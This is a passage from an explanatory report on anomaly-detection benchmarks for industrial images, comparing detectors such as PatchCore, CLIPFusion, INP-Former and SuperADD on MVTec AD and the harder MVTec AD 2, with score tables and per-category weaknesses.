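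Pretrained models have sharply reduced the number of normal images needed for MVTec AD. *CLIP Meets Diffusion* (2025) compares PatchCore with WinCLIP, which builds on CLIP, and with a new detector, CLIPFusion, which combines CLIP with a diffusion model. In the comparison by *CLIP Meets Diffusion*, the mean image-level AUCs were:

| Normal images per category | PatchCore | WinCLIP | CLIPFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
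| 0 | – | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 88.8% | 95.2% | 96.8% |

Both CLIP-based detectors did better with no images of the product than PatchCore did with four. Adding images did not help in every category. CLIPFusion's AUC on capsules fell from 88.1% with no normal images to 83.6% with one, perhaps because a single capsule represents the others poorly.

MVTec AD is now too easy to separate the best methods when they train on the full training set. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports an image-level AUC of 99.67% for INP-Former, which uses a vision transformer to rebuild only the normal content of an image and flags the areas it rebuilds badly. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) reports that leading detectors often differ by less than one percentage point at locating defects on the older benchmarks, and introduces a harder benchmark.

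MVTec AD 2 has more than 8,000 high-resolution images in eight categories: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. *SuperAD* (2025) explains some of the difficulties. Liquid in the vials bends light, sheet metal reflects its surroundings, walnuts and wall plugs overlap at random, and good pieces of fabric vary widely. The training images show no defects, and some test images have lighting that the training images lack. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, keeps some of the test labels secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a detector on the test set.

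INP-Former did far worse on MVTec AD 2 than on MVTec AD. After it was retrained on the new categories, its image-level AUC on the public test images was between 62.5% and 65.8%, depending on one setting. This means it ranked more than one in three pairs of normal and anomalous images wrongly, compared with about one in 300 on MVTec AD. These figures come from a single training run per setting, but random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

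Researchers usually compare detectors on MVTec AD 2 by how accurately they mark the defective pixels. The F1 score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This metric depends on a fixed threshold, so it isn't comparable with AUC. In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) compared their entry for a 2026 challenge with earlier detectors on the secret part of the test set. ISVL and RoBiS, two of the strongest entries from 2025, are largely based on INP-Former.

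| Detector | F1, lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| RoBiS | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

SuperADD has the highest average in this table, and it uses neither outliers nor synthetic anomalies. Like PatchCore, it stores features of normal images and measures how far a test image's features are from the nearest stored ones, but its features come from DINOv3, a much larger pretrained model with about 840 million parameters. It also processes each image in overlapping sections and cleans up the resulting map of defects. Roming and colleagues set the threshold using normal images left out of the memory bank, whereas the original version of SuperAD used labelled test images to choose a threshold for each category.

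SuperADD randomly makes its normal images up to 20% brighter or darker before storing their features. The altered images teach the detector what to accept, whereas CutPaste alters images to teach the network what possible defects look like. Someone still has to foresee which changes are harmless.

The averages don't show how much the results differ between categories. SuperADD's F1 score under the training lighting was 88.5% on fabric but only 11.6% on cans, and with mixed lighting the score on cans fell to 0.4%. Some defects on the cans are barely visible even to people. The detector located tiny flaws in rice and walnuts but often missed very thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly.

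It also had trouble with missing parts, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or an empty vial. Larger pretrained models alone may not solve this, because plain background where a part is missing can still match background stored from elsewhere in the normal images.
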